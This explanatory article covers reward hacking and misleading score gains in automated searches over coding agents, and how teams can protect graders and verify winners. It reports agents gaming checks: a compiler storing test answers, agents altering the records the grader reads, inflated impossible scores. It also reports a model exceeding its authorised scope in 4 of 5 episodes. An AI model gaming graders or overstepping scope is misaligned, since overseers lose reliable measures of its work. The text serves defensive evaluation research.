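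SpecBench's gap is similarly ambiguous. Zhao and colleagues call it the "reward hacking gap", but it also includes failures to generalise that involve no cheating. In their manual review, deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent had written features that worked separately but not together. One agent may have been trying to build a working database, but the result passed only 35% of the hidden tests, despite passing all the visible ones, because its grouping code could not find columns from a joined table.

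Another compiler, which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision, shows that a gap between visible and hidden test scores can appear without any search on SpecBench. Its developers had tested it on a large public collection of valid C programs. It passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, failing mainly because it accepted invalid programs that a compiler should reject. The 14.5-point gap reflects the lack of invalid programs in its original tests.

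Adding visible tests of combined features helps show whether an agent fails because it lacks the ability or because the visible tests don't cover the work. When Zhao and colleagues added such tests, the gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agent could do the work once the tests covered it. That task has only 11 hidden tests, though, so the drop amounts to about three tests in a single run. The gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks.

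The SpecBench searches varied the programs and kept the agent designs fixed. They show how selection on visible tests can favour a bad program, but they don't measure how often a search over agent designs would favour a bad agent. An exploit in an agent design could do more damage because it might affect every program the agent writes.

### How a false score spreads through an archive

When the search uses high scorers as parents, their flaws can pass to later candidates, because each child starts as a copy of its parent's code and keeps any flaw the edit doesn't remove. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent's weight in parent selection rises with its score and is divided by 1 + n, where n is its number of working children.

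An agent with no children and a false score of 0.9 has a weight of 0.98. A childless agent with an accurate score has a weight of 0.50 if it scores 0.5 and 0.047 if it scores 0.2. The false score therefore gets about twice the weight of an accurate 0.5 and 21 times that of an accurate 0.2, and these ratios hold whenever the agents have equal numbers of children.

A flaw in the grader does the most damage early in a search, when accurate scores are still low. Suppose one agent with a false score of 0.9 competes with nine correctly scored agents, and none of the ten has children yet. If the other nine each score 0.2, the search picks the falsely scored agent as the parent in 70% of draws. If they each score 0.5, it picks that agent in 18% of draws. A greedy search, which always branches from the top scorer, would pick it every time in both cases.

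Dividing by 1 + n limits how often a single agent is drawn, but not how often its family is. Suppose the agent with the false score of 0.9 has three children that inherited both its flaw and its score, while each of the nine agents with accurate scores of 0.5 has one child that also scores 0.5. The flawed family makes up 4 of the 22 agents, or 18%, but gets 32% of the draws.

The rule also favors flawed agents over repaired ones. If a child of the flawed agent no longer has the flaw and receives its true score of 0.4, its weight is 0.27, about a quarter of a flawed sibling's. Real improvements among the flawed agents may also go unnoticed, because the flaw already gives them all high scores. Exploits that produce a perfect score can't spread this way, since the rule excludes agents with perfect scores as parents, but the search could still return such an agent as its winner.

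False scores can spread differently in other searches. In Meta Agent Search, the meta-agent reads the code and score of every earlier candidate, so it could copy an exploit into a design that is not descended from the candidate that used it. The Huxley-Gödel Machine pools the results of an agent and its descendants. If an agent that does not exploit the grader succeeded in four of ten runs, and three children that do exploit it each succeeded in nine of ten, the pooled success rate would be 31 in 40, or 78%. The search would then return to the parent for more children, although its high pooled rate came from the children's exploit.

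### Recognising a misleading gain

Sudden jumps in the score are easy to find, but both exploits and honest searches produce them. The perfect scorer in the hallucination experiment needed only two modifications, and the lookup table raised the compiler's visible score from 53% to 97%. Pelleriti and colleagues examined 121 evolutionary searches over programs and also usually found a large jump followed by little further progress. On the programming-contest problems, the typical run reached its best score about halfway through, and only about four edits separated the starting program from the final one.

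A jump in score therefore justifies a closer look but doesn't prove exploitation. Checking which tasks changed from failure to success can help explain it. Better file editing should mainly help on tasks where editing had gone wrong, whereas exploiting a flaw in the grader may turn unrelated failures into passes at once. A candidate that suddenly solves long tasks with very little work also deserves attention, although it may have found a more efficient method.

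Another sign is a gain that disappears under a different test. If the score rises on visible tests but not on hidden ones, the change has improved something that only the visible tests measure. Zhang and colleagues cite their agents' success on other benchmarks and models as evidence that the improvements were general. That is reasonable evidence against memorised answers, but an exploit can also transfer if both benchmarks share a weakness.

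Failure to transfer is harder to interpret. The Darwin Gödel Machine's Polyglot agent lost most of its advantage when moved from o3-mini to other models. Its workflow may have made up for weaknesses in o3-mini that the other models didn't have, so the loss doesn't show that the agent had exploited the tests.

Reading an agent's code is often the best way to find out why it scored well. Edits to logging, test files or the format of results need particular attention, as do tables of expected outputs and special cases for individual tasks. Zhang and colleagues inspected logs and code changes by hand because the model that proposed improvements to their coding agents could read the hidden tests. They found no sign of memorised solutions.

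Reading every edit takes time, so Pelleriti and colleagues had a language model label each one with one or more of nine types, such as bug fix, new program structure or adjusted constants. In a sample of 200 edits, its labels exactly matched a person's for 74.5%. Adjusting constants was the most common type, but edits that changed the program's structure, made it more efficient or brought in an outside library were more likely to raise the score. The labels help trace a gain to a type of edit, but they can't confirm that the gain is genuine, because a new structure can also exploit a grader.

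Experiments on the saved search can give a firmer answer. Pelleriti and colleagues' software can rerun the prompt that produced a breakthrough, automatically tune a program's constants to see how much of the gain they explain, or remove part of a program and rescore it. To check a suspicious edit, a team could undo it alone and run both versions on the visible and hidden tests. If undoing it lowers the visible score by 20 points and leaves the hidden score unchanged, the edit probably exploited the visible tests or fitted them too closely.

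## Protecting the grader and checking the winner

A team can explain a false gain afterward by undoing a suspicious edit. It can also make false gains rarer by protecting the grader before the search, inspecting high-scoring designs during it, and testing the winner on tasks the search never used. Much of the published advice on these steps describes what companies do, with no measurement of whether it works.

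### Before the search

The grader should run where candidates cannot alter it. The agent works in one container, a sealed-off software environment. When it finishes, a separate program copies only its output, such as a patch, into a clean container that holds the tests. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this arrangement for training a language model rather than searching over agent designs, but the same problem arises in both. For command-line tasks, the company at first ran the agent and the grader in one environment. It separated them after finding that the shared environment was generally not robust to reward hacking. It also removed later changes from its copies of software projects, because they could contain the answer.

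Running the grader in a second container costs little compared with the model calls. But the grader still receives the agent's output, and most test suites have to run that output. Separation also fails if the candidate writes the records that the grader reads, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's candidates did in the hallucination experiment. A program outside the candidate has to write them.

The grader needs testing too. For each command-line task, Reflection AI required a reference solution to earn full marks in five out of five runs, and a do-nothing script to earn zero in all five. For 60 tasks, that takes 600 grader runs and no agent runs. These checks catch graders that are consistently wrong more reliably than those that are only sometimes wrong. A grader that rejects a correct solution 20% of the time has a 33% chance of accepting it five times in a row.

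The company also had an adversarial agent try to earn full marks with wrong or incomplete work, and dropped every task on which the agent succeeded. This requires at least one agent run per task and finds only the weaknesses that this agent can find. Reflection AI reports no comparison with training without these safeguards. In an evaluation by the security company Gray Swan, there were 6 of 44 episodes in which the finished model chose an insecure fix that passed the tests. The model also went beyond its authorised scope in 4 of 5 episodes of an exercise that it could not otherwise complete.

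Correctness should be a pass-or-fail condition instead of one term in a weighted score. Suppose the score is the share of bugs repaired minus half the share of bugs whose repair breaks other code. A careless agent repairs 60% of bugs, but half of those repairs break other code, so it scores 0.60 − 0.15 = 0.45. A careful agent repairs 42% of bugs, including 2% where the repair breaks other code, so it scores 0.42 − 0.01 = 0.41 and loses. If a repair counts only when it breaks nothing, the careful agent wins by 40% to 30%. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, which advises users of AlphaEvolve, warns that a search may accept a penalty because ignoring the constraint still gives a higher score, and it recommends a much larger penalty.

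A strict condition treats a nearly correct output like a useless one. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* therefore recommends partial credit, with a score of 0.8 for a program that passes four tests out of five, and soft penalties even for hard constraints. This conflicts with the company's advice, described earlier, to treat correctness as a gate. One compromise is to rank candidates by the number of tasks they solve completely and use partial credit only to break ties. Partial credit then guides the search early on, when most candidates solve nothing, but never ranks a candidate above one that solves more tasks. Weak tests can still let an incorrect output meet the condition.

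Some of those tests should stay hidden from both the agent and the meta-agent, as SpecBench's lookup-table compiler showed. Google Cloud advises keeping the scoring logic in a separate file that the model cannot see. Hiding this information means the meta-agent learns less from each failure, so the search may need more candidates. Hidden tests can also miss the same failures as the visible ones if the same people wrote both.

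Google Cloud also lists some quick checks, but they suit ordinary algorithms better than agents. Its ban on code that uses operating-system functions would exclude most coding agents, which need to open files and run commands. Running a candidate twice and requiring identical output would also reject agents that aren't cheating. Confirming that the code outside the editable part is unchanged does work for agents, as does looking into runs that finish implausibly fast.

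### During the search

A false score does more damage once its candidate becomes a parent, so a high-scoring candidate needs inspection before the search builds on it. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, a system that searches over programs and includes this step. After each candidate gets its score, a second agent reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluation. Candidates that the second agent flags as exploits cannot become parents.

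The test problem was to pack 26 circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The reader always ran on the cheaper of two models, GPT-5.1-codex-mini. Each row of the table covers two searches with the reader and two without it, all with the same token budget.

| Model writing the candidates | Could consult past attempts | Flagged by the reader | Best score with the reader | Best valid score without it |
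|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-codex | yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-codex | no | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | no | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |

Ishibashi and colleagues report no hand-labelled sample, so the reader's detection and false-alarm rates are unknown. The share of candidates it flagged is a poor substitute. If 5% of candidates were exploits, and the reader caught 90% of them but also flagged 10% of honest candidates, it would flag 14% of all candidates, and two-thirds of those flags would be false alarms. The reader flagged none of the cheaper model's roughly 376 programs, so it probably flags fewer than 1% of honest programs of that kind, though the stronger model's honest programs may look more suspicious.

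Some of the exploits were certainly real, because the stronger model's searches without the reader recorded scores above ten billion. The circles' total area cannot exceed 1, so their radii cannot add up to more than √(26/π), or about 2.88. After these searches, the researchers discarded every score above 3. They conclude that the reader helped the stronger model, but the best remaining packings were at least as good as those found with the reader. The reader also used tokens, and the stronger model produced about a quarter fewer candidates when the reader was on.

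This evidence comes from only two searches per condition on a single problem, so it doesn't settle whether such a reader is worthwhile. A search over agents needs such a reader more, because it has no equivalent of the 2.88 limit. A success rate of 90% may be suspicious, but it isn't impossible.

A second, stricter grader can make the verdicts more reliable. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found that a reward-hacking strategy learned by one coding agent can spread to other agents that work with it. To count such cases, they needed a definition that would not confuse cheating with ordinary mistakes. They call an output a confirmed hack only if it meets two criteria:

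- the code contains a suspect pattern from a fixed list;
- the output passes a lenient grader and fails a strict one.

The lenient grader is an ordinary test framework, and the strict one runs the program separately and compares the answers itself. Neither a suspect pattern in the code nor a failure on the strict grader is enough alone to show cheating. The pattern may be in code that never runs, or in a solution that is correct anyway. An output can also fail the strict grader for an innocent reason, such as a difference in formatting. For outputs that pass the lenient grader, a search could act on the four combinations of these two signs as follows.

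| | Passes the strict grader | Fails the strict grader |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect pattern present | Read the code before using the candidate as a parent | Treat as an exploit and bar the candidate |
| No suspect pattern | Continue | Read a sample: ordinary bug, faulty test or unknown exploit |

The researchers inspected 400 randomly chosen outputs that met both criteria, 200 for each of two patterns, and confirmed that all 400 were hacks, so the share of false alarms among such outputs is probably below 1%. They report no check of the outputs that were not flagged as hacks, so nobody knows how many hacks the definition misses. It cannot detect new patterns. It also misses stored answers, because they pass the strict grader too, and hidden tests are the better defence against those.

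Running the strict grader on saved outputs needs no new model calls, though someone has to write the grader. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues also tested agents that read each output and accept or reject it. These agents blocked most hacks, but even the ones that let almost no hacks through rejected some genuine solutions. Most of the agents accepted more hacks when they could see that the output had passed the ordinary tests, so a reviewing agent probably shouldn't see a candidate's score. It also makes sense to have a person review flagged candidates instead of deleting them.

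### Why a test set wears out

A final test set gives a fair estimate only if the candidate does not depend on it. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains how repeated use breaks this condition. If a team changes the agent after seeing its test score, the new version depends partly on the test set, and its next score partly measures how well the team has fitted the agent to those tasks.

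Suppose a team tries 20 edits that have no effect on average. On one test set, each edit happens to move the score up or down, with a standard deviation of one point. Choosing the best single edit gives a false gain of about 1.9 points. If the team instead keeps every edit that raised the score, it keeps about ten, with an average false gain of 0.8 points each. If their effects add up, the combined agent appears eight points better. Testing on new tasks would expose the error, but rerunning the same tests would not, because the edits really do help on those tasks.

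Dwork and colleagues give a simple limit on the damage. Suppose a candidate chosen without the test set has a probability β of getting a badly misleading score. If everything the team has already learned from the set fits into k yes-or-no answers, there are at most 2ᵏ different things it could have learned, and the probability of a badly misleading score is at most

2ᵏ × β.

On a set of 400 tasks, a standard bound puts the chance of overrating an independent candidate by ten percentage points or more at no more than e⁻⁸, or 0.03%. If the search has already received five yes-or-no results from the test set, the limit rises to 1.1%, and after ten it is 34%. An exact score reveals much more because it can take 401 values, so one earlier score raises the limit to 13%, and two raise it above 100%, which makes it useless. These are worst cases, and the usual damage is smaller, but they show why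 a team should use the test set rarely and prefer yes-or-no results to exact scores.

The paper also offers Thresholdout, a method for reusing a test set. The analyst can study the training data freely but can reach the test data only through a program. If a result is about the same on both sets, the program only confirms this. If the results differ too much, it returns the test result with random noise added. The number of questions it can answer grows exponentially with the size of the test set, as long as the number of overfitted results grows no faster than the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points to the limit on overfitted results and proposes a method that returns only yes or no.

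These guarantees describe how the limits grow, but not how many questions a set of 400 agent tasks can support. For a small set, it is simpler to record every use and buy new tasks once the results have influenced a design. A strict grader that rejects candidates during the search also influences which design wins, so the final evaluation should include tests that the grader never used.

### After the search

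The cheapest checks on the winner should come first, because if it fails one, the rest need not be run. Rerunning the winner on the selection tasks shows how much of its score was luck in the model's sampling. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) reran the winners of three searches that designed agents for AIME, an American mathematics competition. The searches were Meta Agent Search, ShinkaEvolve and a baseline that asked a model for 50 designs without showing it any earlier ones. The original validation scores came from three runs per question, and every winner scored lower on validation when it was given ten new runs.

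The winners' scores also fell by more than 10% between the 2024 questions used for selection and the 2025 questions used for testing. Hand-made agents that take a majority vote among several answers lost only about 5%, so harder questions in 2025 probably don't explain the whole drop. All three winners did worse than the majority vote on the test. ShinkaEvolve also had no clear advantage over the simple baseline, since one run of its agent had a 49% chance of beating one run of the baseline's.

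A person should review the winner's changes before the final test, because repairing it afterward would create a new candidate that needs testing on unused tasks. The reviewer can concentrate on the edits that produced the gain and undo any whose effect is unclear. This takes hours instead of weeks, but the reviewer can miss an exploit that looks like a reasonable change.

The final test should happen once, with the number of tasks and repeats fixed beforehand. Gideoni and colleagues recommend at least 300 test questions, counting repeats, and a 95% confidence interval. In their case that meant asking 30 questions ten times each, but repeats cannot replace new questions. Tests on other kinds of task and with other models then show how widely the gain applies. These tests also need many runs, and if the gain does not transfer, that result is hard to interpret.

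A new agent should be compared with a simple baseline that costs the same per task. If the agent makes three attempts, the baseline should get three too. A search method should be compared with a simple one that has the same search budget, model and hints. On the circle-packing problem, ShinkaEvolve matched its developers' published score in all three runs with an expert's hints in its prompt, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt. A team that gave the hints to only one method could easily credit that method for a gain that came from the hints.

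Gideoni and colleagues used more runs to retest the most promising designs from their simple baseline. With this retesting, the baseline selected an agent that performed about as well as a majority vote among ten answers. They estimate that retesting only the top 20% of designs costs half as much as testing every design thoroughly.

### A candidate that rose from 40% to 55%

Suppose a search begins with a bug-fixing agent that solves 24 of 60 selection tasks, or 40%. After 80 candidates, the best one solves 33, or 55%. It costs $6 per task, compared with $2 for the starting agent, and the search cost about $19,000. Even if all 80 candidates were only as good as the starting agent and had independent errors, we would expect the best to score about 55%, as calculated earlier, so the score alone is no reason to accept this candidate.

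The team first runs the saved patches through a strict grader with additional hidden tests. Thirty of the candidate's 33 successful patches still pass, and so do 22 of the starting agent's 24, which reduces the candidate's lead from nine tasks to eight. The candidate's three failing patches look like ordinary mistakes, since none contains a suspect pattern.

Next, the team runs both agents three more times on the 60 tasks, at a cost of $1,440. The candidate succeeds in 85 of 180 runs (47%) and the starting agent in 73 (41%). The lead has shrunk from 15 points to 7, so about half of it was probably luck. An engineer then spends four hours reading the changes, which costs another $360. None of the changes touches the tests or the records, and two seem to matter: the candidate reproduces each bug before editing, and it tries again when a repair fails.

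Given the retries, one baseline is to let the starting agent make three attempts for the same $6 and submit the patch that passes the most visible tests. The team has set aside 800 unused tasks in two batches of 400 and decided in advance that a lead of less than 3 points isn't worth having. Looking at the results twice raises the chance of a false positive, so the team uses intervals of 2.18 standard errors on either side instead of the usual 1.96.

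On the first batch, which costs $5,600, the candidate solves 190 tasks (47.5%), the starting agent 164 (41.0%) and the baseline 174 (43.5%). The candidate and the starting agent get different results on 98 tasks. By the formula for paired comparisons, the standard error of the 6.5-point lead is

√((0.245 − 0.065²) / 400) = 2.5 points,

and the interval runs from 1.2 to 11.8. The candidate is very likely better than the agent it came from. Its lead over the baseline is 4.0 points, with an interval from −1.1 to 9.1, which is compatible both with no advantage and with a large one. The team therefore runs these two agents on the second batch, for $4,800. Over all 800 tasks, the lead is 4.5 points and the interval is 0.9 to 8.1.

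Finally, the team compares the candidate with the starting agent on 200 tasks in another programming language and on 200 tasks with a different model. The candidate leads by 3.0 points in the first test and 3.5 in the second, but both leads are within the margin of error. At the same prices, these tests cost $3,200.

| Check | Result for this candidate | Would justify rejection | Would call for more testing |
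|---|---|---|---|
| Strict grader | Leads by 8 tasks instead of 9 | The lead disappears and the failed patches contain suspect patterns | The lead disappears for no clear reason |
| Fresh runs | 47% against 41% | No lead, such as 41% against 41% | A lead of one or two points |
| Reading the changes | Nothing suspicious | An edit that stores answers or alters records | An edit with an unclear purpose: undo it and run again |
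| Final test against the starting agent | +6.5 points (1.2 to 11.8) | An interval entirely below 3, such as −8 to 2 | An interval that includes both 0 and 3 |
| Final test against the baseline | +4.0 (−1.1 to 9.1), then +4.5 (0.9 to 8.1) | The same | The result of the first batch |
| Other language and other model | +3.0 and +3.5, within error | A clear loss where the team plans to use the agent | These results, if the team plans such uses |

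The results justify accepting the candidate for the original model and kind of task. The team should report a gain of about 6.5 points over the starting agent, not 15, and about 4.5 points over the same agent given three attempts. The checks cost $15,400, about four-fifths as much as the search.

If the baseline had solved 47% of the tasks in both batches, the candidate would still have beaten the starting agent, but its lead over the baseline would have been under a point, and the team would have had no unused tasks left to measure it with. The team should then have used the three attempts instead, which cost the same and add far less new code to check.
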